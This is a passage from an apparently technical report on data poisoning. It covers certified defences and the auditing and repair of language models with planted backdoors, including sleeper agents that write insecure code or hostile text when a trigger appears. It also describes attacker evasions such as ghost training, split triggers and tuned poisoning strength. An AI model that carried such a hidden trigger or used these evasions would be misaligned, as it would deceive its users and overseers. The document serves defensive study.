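A vote among k models can tolerate at most k/2 changes to the training data, so using more models raises that limit. But each model then learns from fewer images and makes more mistakes, which reduces the winning answer's lead in the vote. Digits are so easy to classify that 20 images per model were enough. With road signs and CIFAR-10, using more models lowered the accuracy and weakened the guarantee.

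The results are much better if the developer trusts the pictures and doubts only their labels. All the models can then share features learned from every picture, and she splits only the labels among them. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version tolerated 392 false labels at 89.0% accuracy. It doesn't protect against pictures an attacker has added or altered.

### What it takes to tolerate 250 documents

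Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents to plant a gibberish backdoor in every model size they tested, so a developer might want to tolerate at least that many. The winning answer then needs a lead of 500 votes, which requires 500 separately trained models even if they all agree. If the right answer usually wins by 80% to 10%, the developer needs 715 models.

Training all the models need not take more computation in total, because each sees only a small part of the data, but this also limits what each can learn. The largest model in the gibberish experiments trained on 260 billion tokens. Divided among 500 models, that is 520 million tokens each, which at 20 tokens per parameter is enough for a model with 26 million parameters. Even a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would leave only 20 billion for each model, enough for about a billion parameters. Voting corrects mistakes that the models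 make independently, but it can't add an ability that all 500 lack.

Wang and Feizi reduced the computation such ensembles need. The computation in a typical network grows with the square of the width of its layers, so they divided the width by the square root of the number of models. On 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, reduced in size, they trained 16 narrow networks in a total of 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide network. The ensemble still took 78 seconds to classify the 50,000 test pictures, compared with 14 for the wide network, because some of the computation doesn't shrink as fast as the square of the width. An ensemble of 16 models can tolerate at most 8 poisoned pictures out of 1.28 million.

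Other researchers have obtained stronger guarantees from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models, following a fixed pattern that the attacker can't choose, but the developer has to train many times more models. Another method needs no extra models and holds a run-off between the models' two leading answers.

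A developer could also count contributors instead of examples, because the proof requires only that the attacker's examples end up in few parts. If the washing-machine company hashes each forum answer's text, the repair-shop owner's 60 answers can change 60 votes, and the company needs a lead of 120. If it hashes the account name instead, all the answers from one account go to the same model, so an attacker with six accounts can change six votes, and a lead of 12 is enough. This depends on reliable records of who wrote what, and it won't stop someone who can open hundreds of accounts. Wang and Feizi describe a related method that splits data by collection time, which protects against attacks that start late or don't last long.

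Another drawback, which more computing doesn't remove, is that a model whose answer can't be changed by any 60 examples also can't learn that answer from 60 honest ones. Suppose 40 customers explain how to fix a fault that the company's staff never mention. An assistant that provably ignores 60 malicious answers will ignore those 40 as well. Much of a language model's usefulness comes from facts that appear in only a few documents, so this drawback matters more for language models than for a classifier of road signs.

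### How much poison any method could tolerate

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that a better method could improve on these methods only by a constant factor. They propose that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, no method that trains on N examples can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. They assume an attacker who can add and remove examples and knows what clean data looks like.

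In a simplified version of the argument, the right answer to some question differs between two possible worlds, but 99% of the data looks the same in both. A learner needs to see roughly 100 examples to have a good chance of finding one that distinguishes the worlds. A training set of 10,000 contains about 100 such examples. If the attacker replaces them so that the data from both worlds looks identical, no method can tell which answer is right. This takes about 100 changes, which is N/n, the size of the training set (10,000) divided by the number of examples the learner needs (100).

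Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three idealized problems, but not for neural networks trained on real data. In one, the learner has to memorize unrelated facts, so it can learn each fact only from examples about that fact. An attacker targeting a fact then needs to change about as many examples as mention it. The toy mail filter behaved similarly. For the washing-machine company, this would mean that 140 honest answers about drum bearings can't protect against many more than 140 poisoned ones, however much data it has about other faults.

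If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation is close to the best possible method. With n examples in each part there are N/n models, and a clear majority vote can tolerate a number of poisoned examples equal to a fixed fraction of N/n. Developers would then gain most from models that can learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on randomly altered copies of the pictures as well as the originals. This roughly doubled the number of poisoned pictures the method could tolerate on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on road signs, at similar accuracy.

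Wang and colleagues also looked into an apparent counterexample. In an earlier comparison, a defence that classifies each picture by its nearest neighbours had tolerated far more poison than partition aggregation, at least where low accuracy was acceptable. Partition aggregation did about as well once each of its voting models was a nearest-neighbour classifier. So the advantage had come from using a learner that needs less data, as the conjecture predicts.

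The conjecture limits how much poison the best defence could tolerate. It is consistent with the finding that a near-constant number of documents can poison models of very different sizes, because those models had no defence. If n stays the same while a developer collects ten times as much data, the limit also rises tenfold. More clean data could therefore protect a model whose training makes good use of it, even though it hardly helped in ordinary training. Nobody knows n for a language model's answers, so developers can't yet use the conjecture to work out how much poison is too much.

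### Differential privacy

Researchers designed differential privacy to stop a model from revealing what any one person's record contained. It limits how much each record can affect the model, so it also limits the effect of a poisoned example. The usual method, DP-SGD, shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a maximum length, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. For instance, if the maximum is 1, it reduces a gradient of (30, −40), which has length 50, to (0.6, −0.8).

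Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the standard definition. For any two datasets A and B that differ in one example, and any set S of possible results,

> P(result in S when training on A) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S when training on B) + δ

A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise, and δ allows for a small chance of failure. Let S be all the models that contain a certain backdoor, and ignore δ for now. Replacing one clean example with a poisoned one multiplies the probability of getting such a model by at most e^ε. Replacing a second multiplies it by at most e^ε again, so for k examples the factor is e^(kε). Suppose ε is 0.1 and clean training would produce the unwanted behaviour 1% of the time:

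| Poisoned examples | Largest possible factor | Largest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 50 | 148 | no limit |
| 250 | about 70 billion | no limit |

With 47 or more poisoned examples, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The δ term also grows with every added example. These figures assume a strict setting of ε = 0.1, and at ε = 1, ten poisoned examples are enough to raise the bound by a factor of 22,000.

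An attack can fail even when the guarantee is empty. Sosnin and colleagues note that audits of private models have found real attackers to be weaker than the guarantees allow for. Work from 2023, cited by Rose and Oprea (2026) in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, also improved the calculation for groups of examples. Still, differential privacy gives useful proofs mainly against a handful of poisoned examples, so a developer facing hundreds would have to rely on experiments.

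### Guarantees for text and tool calls

Voting on text is harder than voting on labels because a language model chooses each token based on the ones before it. If an attacker changes the first token, the votes on all the later ones no longer apply. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have all the models vote on each token before any of them continues, which makes a passage as safe as its least safe token.

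Ghitu and Wicker also distinguish resistance to any change in the output, which they call stability, from resistance to a particular harmful output, which they call validity. Suppose 20 models cast 10 votes for "repair", 8 for "replace" and 2 for a dangerous instruction. An attacker can make "replace" win by changing two votes, which may be harmless. Making the dangerous instruction win takes six changed votes, because it has to overtake both of the other answers.

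Their formula for validity, as printed, mistakenly gives the number of votes the harmful output ends up with instead of the number the attacker has to change. If a harmless output leads a harmful one by 10 votes to 5, three changed votes reverse the result, but the formula gives 8. The two numbers are the same when the harmful output starts with no votes. It is unclear whether the experiments used the printed version, so the stability results are safer to rely on.

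In the largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker trained an agent to choose which software tool to call. They split 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2, a model with a billion parameters, on each part. For the median test request, an attacker would have needed to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. The highest guarantee possible with 500 parts is 250. The guarantee covers whether an attacker can change the agent's choice, not whether that choice is correct. The agent called the right tool in 67% of tests, compared with 40% before fine-tuning.

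Training and deploying all 500 models took less than two hours on one graphics processor. Each answer then took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, because the processor ran the models one after another. When Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned only the last three layers, answering was up to six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee fell to 163 changes.

They also tested preference training, with 20 parts and three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. With a simple vote, the first token of the answer was safe from nine changes to the data for 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. A run-off raised this to between 42% and 62%. Even with a run-off, the protected part of an answer averaged only about eight tokens against one change to the data and about one token against nine.

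The paper's headline figure of over 90% validity against nine changes comes from a calculation in which the attacker has to spread his changes over a batch of 100 prompts. An attacker who needs only one harmful answer has no reason to do that, and for single prompts the figures were 26% to 55%.

Finally, they poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than 20 models can provably tolerate, with a backdoor that made the models mention a chosen topic, such as Tesla. With a single model, the trigger raised the share of answers that mentioned the topic by up to 49 percentage points, and with 20 voting models by less than 6. However, the single model trained for 5,000 steps and each of the 20 for 250, so the voting models may have had too few updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. Testing a single model after 250 steps would show how much the voting contributed.

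These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning or preference data. The 500 tool-calling models are copies of one pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could give the attacker all 500 votes.

### Following every possible training run

A developer doesn't need to train hundreds of models if they can calculate every result that one training run could have had. Abstract gradient training, a method from Sosnin and colleagues, keeps a lower and an upper limit for each parameter instead of a single value, and updates both at every training step.

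Suppose a model has one parameter, now at 1.00, and a learning rate of 0.1. A batch of four examples has gradients 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, so the parameter would normally move to 1 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.975. An attacker may have replaced one of the four examples, and the training procedure limits every gradient to between −1 and 1. At one extreme, the attacker replaced the 0.4 with −1, making the average −0.1 and the parameter 1.01. At the other, the attacker replaced the 0.1 with 1, making the average 0.475 and the parameter 0.9525. Whatever the attacker did, the parameter now lies between 0.9525 and 1.01, and the next step has to account for every value in that range. If every value in the final range gives the same answer to a test input, no permitted attack could have changed that answer.

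With these simple ranges, the method typically adds less than twice the normal running time. But it overestimates what the attacker can do, because it assumes the worst for each parameter separately. The poisoned example that pushes one parameter highest usually isn't the one that pushes another highest, but the method counts both effects in full. The error grows with every training step, and Sosnin and colleagues often needed larger batches or fewer passes over the data to get a useful guarantee. They also report weaker guarantees for classifiers with many classes than for those with two. A language model would be an especially hard case, because it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

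*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids overestimating the damage an attacker can do. It writes the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as a single optimization problem, whose solution is the most damaging attack possible. The resulting guarantee is exact, but it applies only to one fixed random seed and one order of the data.

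This works only for small linear models, because the problem grows extremely fast. In the similar formulation from 2025, the number of yes-or-no variables grows with the number of neurons, the batch size and the number of training steps. A network with two layers of 100 neurons, trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 100, would need about 20 million such variables. The exact method is more useful for checking methods that need less computation. On a small problem, a researcher can compare the true worst case with the limits from abstract gradient training and see where those limits overestimate it.

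### Adding noise to the data and the input

Rose and Oprea certify predictions by randomizing the training data. Their procedure draws a random sample of the training set, adds noise to the inputs and labels, trains a classifier and applies it to a noisy copy of the test input. The final prediction is the one this procedure produces most often.

Sampling alone gives some protection. Suppose 10 of 50,000 examples are poisoned and each classifier trains on 100 randomly drawn ones. Only about 2% of the samples contain any poison, so the probability of each answer can change by at most 2 percentage points. If the leading answer has a probability of 60% and the next one 30%, the attacker can't reverse their order without more than 80 poisoned examples. With 250, about 39% of the samples contain poison, and the leading answer is no longer guaranteed to stay ahead.

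The calculation gets much harder when the defender adds noise and the attacker can also alter the test input, for example by adding a trigger. Rose and Oprea handle this with f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. A developer sets four limits: how many training examples the attacker can replace, how much the attacker can alter each example's input, how much the attacker can alter its label, and how large a trigger the attacker can add to the test input. The method then calculates the largest possible difference between the clean and poisoned procedures, and whether another answer could overtake the leading one.

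Unlike partition aggregation, this method guarantees that the answer stays the same both when the training data is poisoned and when the attacker adds the trigger to the input. Partition aggregation guarantees only that poison doesn't change the answer to an input that already contains the trigger. The new guarantee holds only for small triggers, and it is hard to define "small" for a phrase in a text. The work covers classifiers with numerical inputs, such as pictures, and the developer has to train many classifiers to estimate the probabilities that the guarantee depends on.

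### Methods without a proof

Other training methods may reduce the effect of poison but offer no guarantee. CROW, which did little against the backdoors in the comparison by Halloran and Bhatt, assumes that a trigger disturbs how a model processes text. A language model processes text in dozens of layers, and in a clean model the internal numbers normally change gradually from one layer to the next. CROW's designers found larger jumps in backdoored models when the trigger was present. Their method fine-tunes the model on a small clean dataset, slightly disturbs the inputs in the direction that causes the largest jumps, and trains the model to keep the jumps small. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, but the method depends on the backdoor causing such jumps, and an attacker who knows this could try to plant one that doesn't.

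Mixing in trusted data is simpler, but it hardly helps against rare triggers. Trusted data is more useful when combined with a vote. The washing-machine company could train each of 120 models on all 9,000 staff answers and split only the 3,000 forum answers among them, 25 to each. A planted forum answer would still affect just one vote, so the proof would hold. To save time, the company could train one model on the staff answers, make 120 copies of it, and then train each copy on its 25 forum answers. If the copies all agreed on an answer, 60 planted forum answers could not have changed it.

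### Between certified models and deployed ones

The certified models are much smaller than the ones companies deploy, or the guarantee covers only the last and smallest part of their training. In experiments with language models, the guarantees covered fine-tuning on 50,000 examples or preference training in 20 parts, and the models had at most 4 billion parameters. None of these methods has produced a useful guarantee for a language model's pretraining data, where strangers contribute the most text.

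One proposal is to accept this and certify only the data that a company adds itself. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) does this for classifiers built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The user supplies a few labelled pictures of each class, and the classifier assigns a new picture to the closest class, based on both these pictures and the class names. To limit the effect of poisoned pictures, it ignores the largest and smallest distances within each class. If the distances to five pictures are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 40, the ordinary average is 10.4, but the average without the extremes is 3.3.

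On one standard test, Lai and colleagues correctly classified and certified 92% of pictures against an attacker who controls three of the examples. The method can check five test pictures in under a second, so computing time is no obstacle. But the proof doesn't cover poisoning of CLIP's own training data, which consists of pictures and captions collected from the web.

The main obstacle for voting models is the time they take to answer. Running all 500 tool-calling models in parallel would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds, but needs far more hardware for each answer. Ghitu and Wicker also let the models vote on five tokens at a time, which cuts the computation needed to check for harmful text to about a fifth, with similar guarantees. Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining abstract gradient training with voting. If a model could provably withstand two poisoned examples, for instance,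 the attacker would need at least three to change its vote.

In principle, a developer could also use the vote only once, to train a single, faster model for deployment. The 500 models would answer a fixed list of trusted prompts, and she would train the new model on the answers whose lead is large enough. Poison within the budget could not have changed any answer she kept, although it could affect which ones she discards. At present this could work for short outputs such as labels or tool names, because the guarantees for longer text cover only a few tokens. It would also require a starting model that nobody has poisoned, and a developer can't use any of these methods to prove that a downloaded model meets this requirement.

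## Auditing and repairing a trained model

A company can search a downloaded model for planted behaviour before relying on it, but it can't prove that nobody poisoned the model. Such a model audit is limited by what the auditor has access to. With the model's weights (its parameters), she can read its internal numbers and calculate gradients. If she can reach the model only through a provider's service, she can send prompts and read answers. If she has a clean reference model, such as the version from before a suspicious round of fine-tuning, she can look for differences between the two. The training data would let her search for the poison itself, but people who publish a model rarely publish all its data.

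A planted behaviour is also easier to find if the auditor already suspects it. If she worries about harmful answers, she can count how often the model refuses harmful requests. But one test model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) brings up whales in the middle of an ordinary answer when the trigger is present, and she probably wouldn't test for that.

### Reconstructing a trigger

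The classic audit method comes from image classifiers. In 2019 Bolun Wang and colleagues presented Neural Cleanse, which searches for a separate patch for each label:

> For label y, find the patch that minimizes (average loss when y is the desired answer) + λ × (size of the patch).

The number λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. Making a clean road-sign classifier label every picture "speed limit" takes a large patch, because the patch has to hide the real sign. A backdoored network has learned a shortcut to the attacker's label, so a small patch is enough.

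Suppose the smallest patches for five labels cover 95, 110, 100, 105 and 12 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 5. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.48, which gives 7.4, and flags any label whose patch is more than twice that, or 14.8 pixels, below the median. The 12-pixel patch is 88 pixels below, so the auditor would suspect that label. But the method can miss large triggers, and it can flag clean networks that have natural triggers.

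This search works badly on text for several reasons. Words can't change gradually as pixels can, so a search that follows gradients often ends at numbers that match no token. The auditor also has to choose which output to look for, which is harder with a language model that can produce any text than with a road-sign classifier that has a few dozen labels. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) adds that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, too many for these methods to search. Many strings can also make a clean language model misbehave, so a string that the search finds may not be a backdoor trigger.

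### Eight hundred poisoned models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how well an auditor can find triggers in language models. They planted backdoors in six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, producing about 800 poisoned models, most with a 10% poison rate. When triggered, the models answered harmful requests, labelled harmful messages "safe", wrote in an exaggeratedly negative tone, or disparaged one named person. The auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour worries her, but has no training data or clean reference model and doesn't know whether the model is poisoned.

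Three gradient-based searches never found a planted trigger. One of them, greedy coordinate gradient, starts with five tokens at the end of a harmful request. It uses gradients to pick promising replacements, tries up to 256 of them, keeps the best and repeats until the model is likely to begin its answer with a phrase of agreement. A second version also pushes the model's internal state away from the direction associated with refusal. Both found jailbreaks unrelated to the backdoor.

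Hughes and colleagues did better with a much simpler method. They added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to about 150 test prompts and ranked the strings by how often the suspected behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. With the trigger in the prompt, one backdoored Llama model with 8 billion parameters complied with 97% of harmful requests.

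However, Hughes and colleagues added the true trigger to a list of candidates otherwise drawn at random from the vocabulary. A real auditor couldn't do that because she wouldn't know the trigger. If the trigger is one token in a vocabulary of 128,000, a random sample of 24,000 has only a 19% chance of including it. She could test the whole vocabulary, which would take about 19 million answers, but she couldn't test every combination of several tokens. The experiment shows that an auditor can recognize many triggers once they are on her list, but finding them is much harder.

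Hughes and colleagues also tried each candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. This may have helped less, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the trigger's position hardly affects whether a backdoor works. Some attacks would defeat a list of single tokens altogether. *Lethe* (2025) describes one that splits the trigger into several tokens in different parts of the prompt and activates only when all of them are present.

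The ranking finds the trigger only if the backdoor is effective and the trigger works better than most other tokens. The paper's abstract mentions only the first condition. In one poisoned classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's first place meant very little. In two other models, the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th, behind jailbreak-like tokens. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model whose output changes so easily is suspicious in itself, and an auditor could reject it without knowing the cause.

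They also found a way to separate triggers from jailbreaks. For an attack on refusals, it starts from a number B that measures how strongly the model's internal state points towards refusing. The quantity σ₁ then measures how much a small change to the input can alter the effect of the parameters on B. For a candidate string c,

> ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

A planted trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, so ρ falls. Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreak-like strings and almost none of the triggers. But the paper gives the threshold as 0.70 when describing the method and 0.80 in the results, so someone should fix a threshold in advance and test it on new models.

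Another clue was the model's score on TruthfulQA, an ordinary benchmark that tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Some backdoors changed this score by up to 10 percentage points, while scores on other benchmarks hardly changed. But these changes were measured against an identical model fine-tuned without the poison, which the auditor in this study doesn't have.

Some triggers are defined by meaning rather than by an exact string, such as any statement that a certain year has arrived. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers by finding a change to the model's internal numbers that produces the bad behaviour, then interpreting that change. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A backdoor can be easier to find if it also responds to inputs other than its intended trigger. In *ToxScreen*, a backdoor trained on several ways of referring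 to Joe Biden also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, so an auditor who tried either name would have found it.

### Getting a model to repeat its poison

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft get their list of candidate triggers from the model itself. Their test models are based on the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024, which behave normally until a trigger appears. When its trigger appears, one kind repeats a hostile sentence whatever the user asked. The other writes insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year.

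The scanner starts by giving the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message. With nothing to respond to, a model often writes something it has memorized from fine-tuning, including poisoned examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing tokens, then looks for character sequences that keep recurring in the output. From these it makes a list of candidate triggers, and scores each candidate x by adding it to a few ordinary prompts:

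> score(x) = average of [a × (attention from the prompt to x) + b × (randomness of the answer) + c × (log-probability of the normal answer)]

Attention measures how much the model uses one part of its input when it processes another. In sleeper agents, attention from the ordinary part of the prompt to the trigger is low, and the trigger makes the model's answer more predictable and its normal answer unlikely. All three effects lower the score. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them makes the model give nearly the same answer to 24 unrelated questions.

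It detected 36 of the 41 models with the hostile sentence and flagged none of the 13 clean models. In three of the five models it missed, it picked part of the hostile sentence instead of the trigger, and in the other two, the trigger never got onto the list. It also flagged five of the six models that wrote insecure code. It flagged one of these because of a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

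Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. But they set the weights a and b differently for the two behaviours, and tested the second with a program that looks for security flaws. An auditor who doesn't suspect insecure code wouldn't know to run that program. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same output, needs access to the model's weights, and may miss other types of backdoor.

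These models were also unusually likely to memorize their poison. Of the 2,600 fine-tuning examples used to teach the hostile sentence, half contained it, whereas fewer than 100 poisoned examples were enough to plant a simple behaviour in GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) applied the memorization test to its own backdoor, with the trigger in only about 5% of the examples, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorized them. The scanner is therefore promising for heavily poisoned models on public repositories, but its results give little indication of whether it would work on a model exposed to a few hundred poisoned documents in pretraining.

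### Comparing the suspect with another model

Haselhorst and colleagues use a reference model, which doesn't have to be the version the attacker started from. They take a public model assumed to be clean and train it to produce the same internal numbers as the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but has no opportunity to learn the backdoor, because those prompts don't contain the trigger. The auditor then runs both models on other prompts and looks for large differences:

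> difference(x) = sum over all layers of ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

Here h stands for the internal numbers in one layer. The difference is largest for the trigger but is also higher than usual for prompts with a similar meaning, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger exactly. In one test model, the trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. On a related measure that compares only the directions of h, prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored 3.7 above.

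They ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by this measure and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, giving credit for related groups among the first ten. The Harry Potter model scored 0.74 and a sleeper agent 0.34, compared with about 0.01 for a random order. But they had added a few groups close to the triggers, thinking that any large collection would contain such groups. As in *ToxScreen*, people who knew the answer helped write the list. The test would be more convincing if someone else chose the prompts before anyone planted the backdoors.

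An attacker who expects such comparisons can train the model to stay close to the original on ordinary prompts. Hughes and colleagues tried this and called it ghost training. It worked for the negative tone, with an average success rate of 68%, excluding the 8-billion-parameter runs, where the training ruined the model. For harmful requests, it lowered the backdoor's own success rate from 39% to 9%. The method by Haselhorst and colleagues might still work against ghost training, because it looks for changes near the trigger, while ghost training hides changes on ordinary prompts. They tested a similar evasion and report that it couldn't suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor.

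### Probes for sleeper agents

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built one from a single question, which asked a sleeper agent whether it was doing something dangerous. They gave the model the question followed by "yes", then the same question followed by "no", and recorded one layer's activations at the last token each time. The difference between the two sets of activations gives the direction that the probe uses.

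Suppose "yes" gives (5, 2) and "no" gives (2, 1), so the direction is the difference, (3, 1). To test a new prompt, the probe multiplies each of the prompt's numbers by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. A prompt that gives (4, 3) scores 3 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 15, and one that gives (1, 2) scores 5. A higher score means the model is more likely to be about to misbehave.

They report the results as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Several such questions gave values above 99%, and the same method found no difference in a model without a backdoor. However, questions about plain facts did almost as well, at up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Many directions separate the two kinds of prompt because the difference between them is so prominent in these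 models' internal state. MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that this prominence may result from how they planted the backdoors, and *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* likewise suggests that the test models may be too simple.

A different backdoor shows how a probe could fail. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a harmless trigger during pretraining that switches its output from English to French. Probes for language still classified the model's internal state as English through most of the later layers, even though it was about to write French. An auditor using such probes on those layers would have missed the planted behaviour.

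Even an excellent probe can't find an unknown trigger before anyone uses it, because it can detect a trigger only in a prompt that contains it. The probe is more useful after release, when the company can run it on every request and withhold answers to suspicious ones.

### Detection depends on how the attacker trained the model

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) found that detectors can fail when an attacker trains a backdoor unusually weakly or strongly. The paper tested two methods that reconstruct triggers and one that looks for unusual statistics in the weights, but no activation probes. The models were small text classifiers for sentiment or hate speech. In 12 of 18 comparisons, weak and strong training both made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did. In one case, the weight-based detector's accuracy on backdoored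 models fell from 100% to 0%.

The detector misses the trigger for different reasons after strong and weak training. After strong training, only the exact trigger works, so nearby gradients no longer lead the search towards it. After weak training, the search can still reach the trigger, but the loss there stays at about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so the detector doesn't flag it.

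An attacker who publishes a finished model can choose all these settings, while one who posts on a forum controls only how many poisoned examples he contributes. The results are therefore most worrying for downloaded models. The test still needs to be repeated on large language models and newer scanners.

### Removing a backdoor

If the company finds the poisoned data and still has the rest of the training data, the surest repair is to retrain the model on the rest. If the company downloaded the model, it has to alter the weights or screen the model's answers.

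In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues showed that normal safety training may not remove a backdoor. They further trained their sleeper agents with examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. The backdoors survived all three methods. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect, because the model can learn to misbehave only when the real trigger is present.

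Continued clean training has the same weakness, because it mainly removes behaviour that the clean examples contradict. It should therefore work better on triggers that are common in ordinary data. For instance, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses test agents that misbehave when the user writes in a certain language. If the trigger is French, French conversations with good answers contradict the backdoor.

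Later methods try to bring out the behaviour without knowing the trigger. In latent adversarial training, the developer searches for changes to the model's internal activations, rather than to the prompt, that make it misbehave, then trains it to behave well despite them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites work in which a version aimed at particular behaviours improved backdoor removal, but warns that it comes with no general guarantee. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which the developer can then use to repair the model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes that the defender plant a backdoor and use it to remove unknown ones, on the theory that they share internal mechanisms.

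Pruning, which deletes parts of the network, also started with image classifiers. Clean pictures leave some of a classifier's neurons almost inactive, and a backdoor may depend on those neurons. Hughes and colleagues tested pruning on their language models. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, cut the success rate of the harmful-request backdoors from about 21% to 10%. Removing half of the other main layers cut it to 7%. Either way, the models kept only about three quarters of their original MMLU score, a loss few companies would accept.

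Pruning was less effective against the negative tone. Removing half of the components lowered the attack's success rate from 46% to 26%, but it also lowered the MMLU score from 58% to 44%. When 90% were removed, the success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, and the models scored no better than chance. The judge may have misclassified some of the broken text as negative, so these last success rates are hard to interpret.

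A repair needs to change the parts that cause the behaviour, which may not be the parts that reveal it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) split the internal numbers of models with a language-switching backdoor into many simpler patterns. Some patterns identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but didn't control the response. Deleting certain other patterns suppressed the language switch.

A developer can also leave the weights alone and filter the answers. CleanGen, introduced in 2024, compares the suspect with a second model each time it produces a token:

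> suspicion = (probability from the suspect) / (probability from the second model)

If the ratio is above a threshold, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the second model. For example, if a backdoored model gives a dangerous command a probability of 0.9 and the second model gives it 0.001, the ratio is 900. With a threshold of 20, CleanGen would replace the command. But it might also replace a correct part number that the washing-machine company taught its assistant. If the assistant gives the number a probability of 0.9 and the second model gives it 0.002, the ratio is 450.

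CleanGen removes some of what legitimate fine-tuning added, unless the second model has learned it too. It also misses subtle preferences, since raising a word's probability from 0.1 to 0.3 gives a ratio of only 3, and it fails if both models contain the same backdoor. In Halloran and Bhatt's comparison, attacks still succeeded about half the time with CleanGen.

### What a negative audit rules out

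Suppose an auditor sends a model n randomly chosen prompts and never sees the planted behaviour. If the behaviour appeared on a share p of such prompts, the chance of missing it every time would be (1 − p)ⁿ. She can be 95% confident that p is no larger than the value for which

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3 / n.

| Prompts without the behaviour | Largest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
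| 300 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

This is useful when ordinary customers' questions trigger the behaviour. The washing-machine company decided that it would investigate if more than 1% of answers about any one fault named an unapproved business. To rule out a rate that high, it needs to ask about 300 test questions on each fault and find no unapproved business in the answers.

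The auditor can learn very little about a rare trigger from this calculation. If one prompt in a billion contains the trigger, she would need about three billion random prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. The failure rate on random prompts is also the wrong one to measure in that case, because an attacker can include the trigger in every prompt he sends.

A targeted audit can tell her more. By Bayes' rule, if q is the probability that the model is poisoned before the audit, and the audit never flags clean models, then

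> probability after a negative audit = q × (1 − recall) / [q × (1 − recall) + (1 − q)].

Suppose 1% of the models on a repository are poisoned:

| Audit | Chance of catching the backdoor | Probability of poison after a negative audit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random prompts, trigger in one prompt per billion | 0.001% | 1.00% |
| A scanner, on a kind of backdoor it usually misses | 10% | 0.90% |
| A scanner as good as Microsoft's on the hostile-sentence models | 88% | 0.12% |

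The auditor can't tell which row applies, because she doesn't know what kind of backdoor the model might contain. The assumption about clean models is also uncertain, because finding no false alarms among 13 clean models is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%, by the calculation above.

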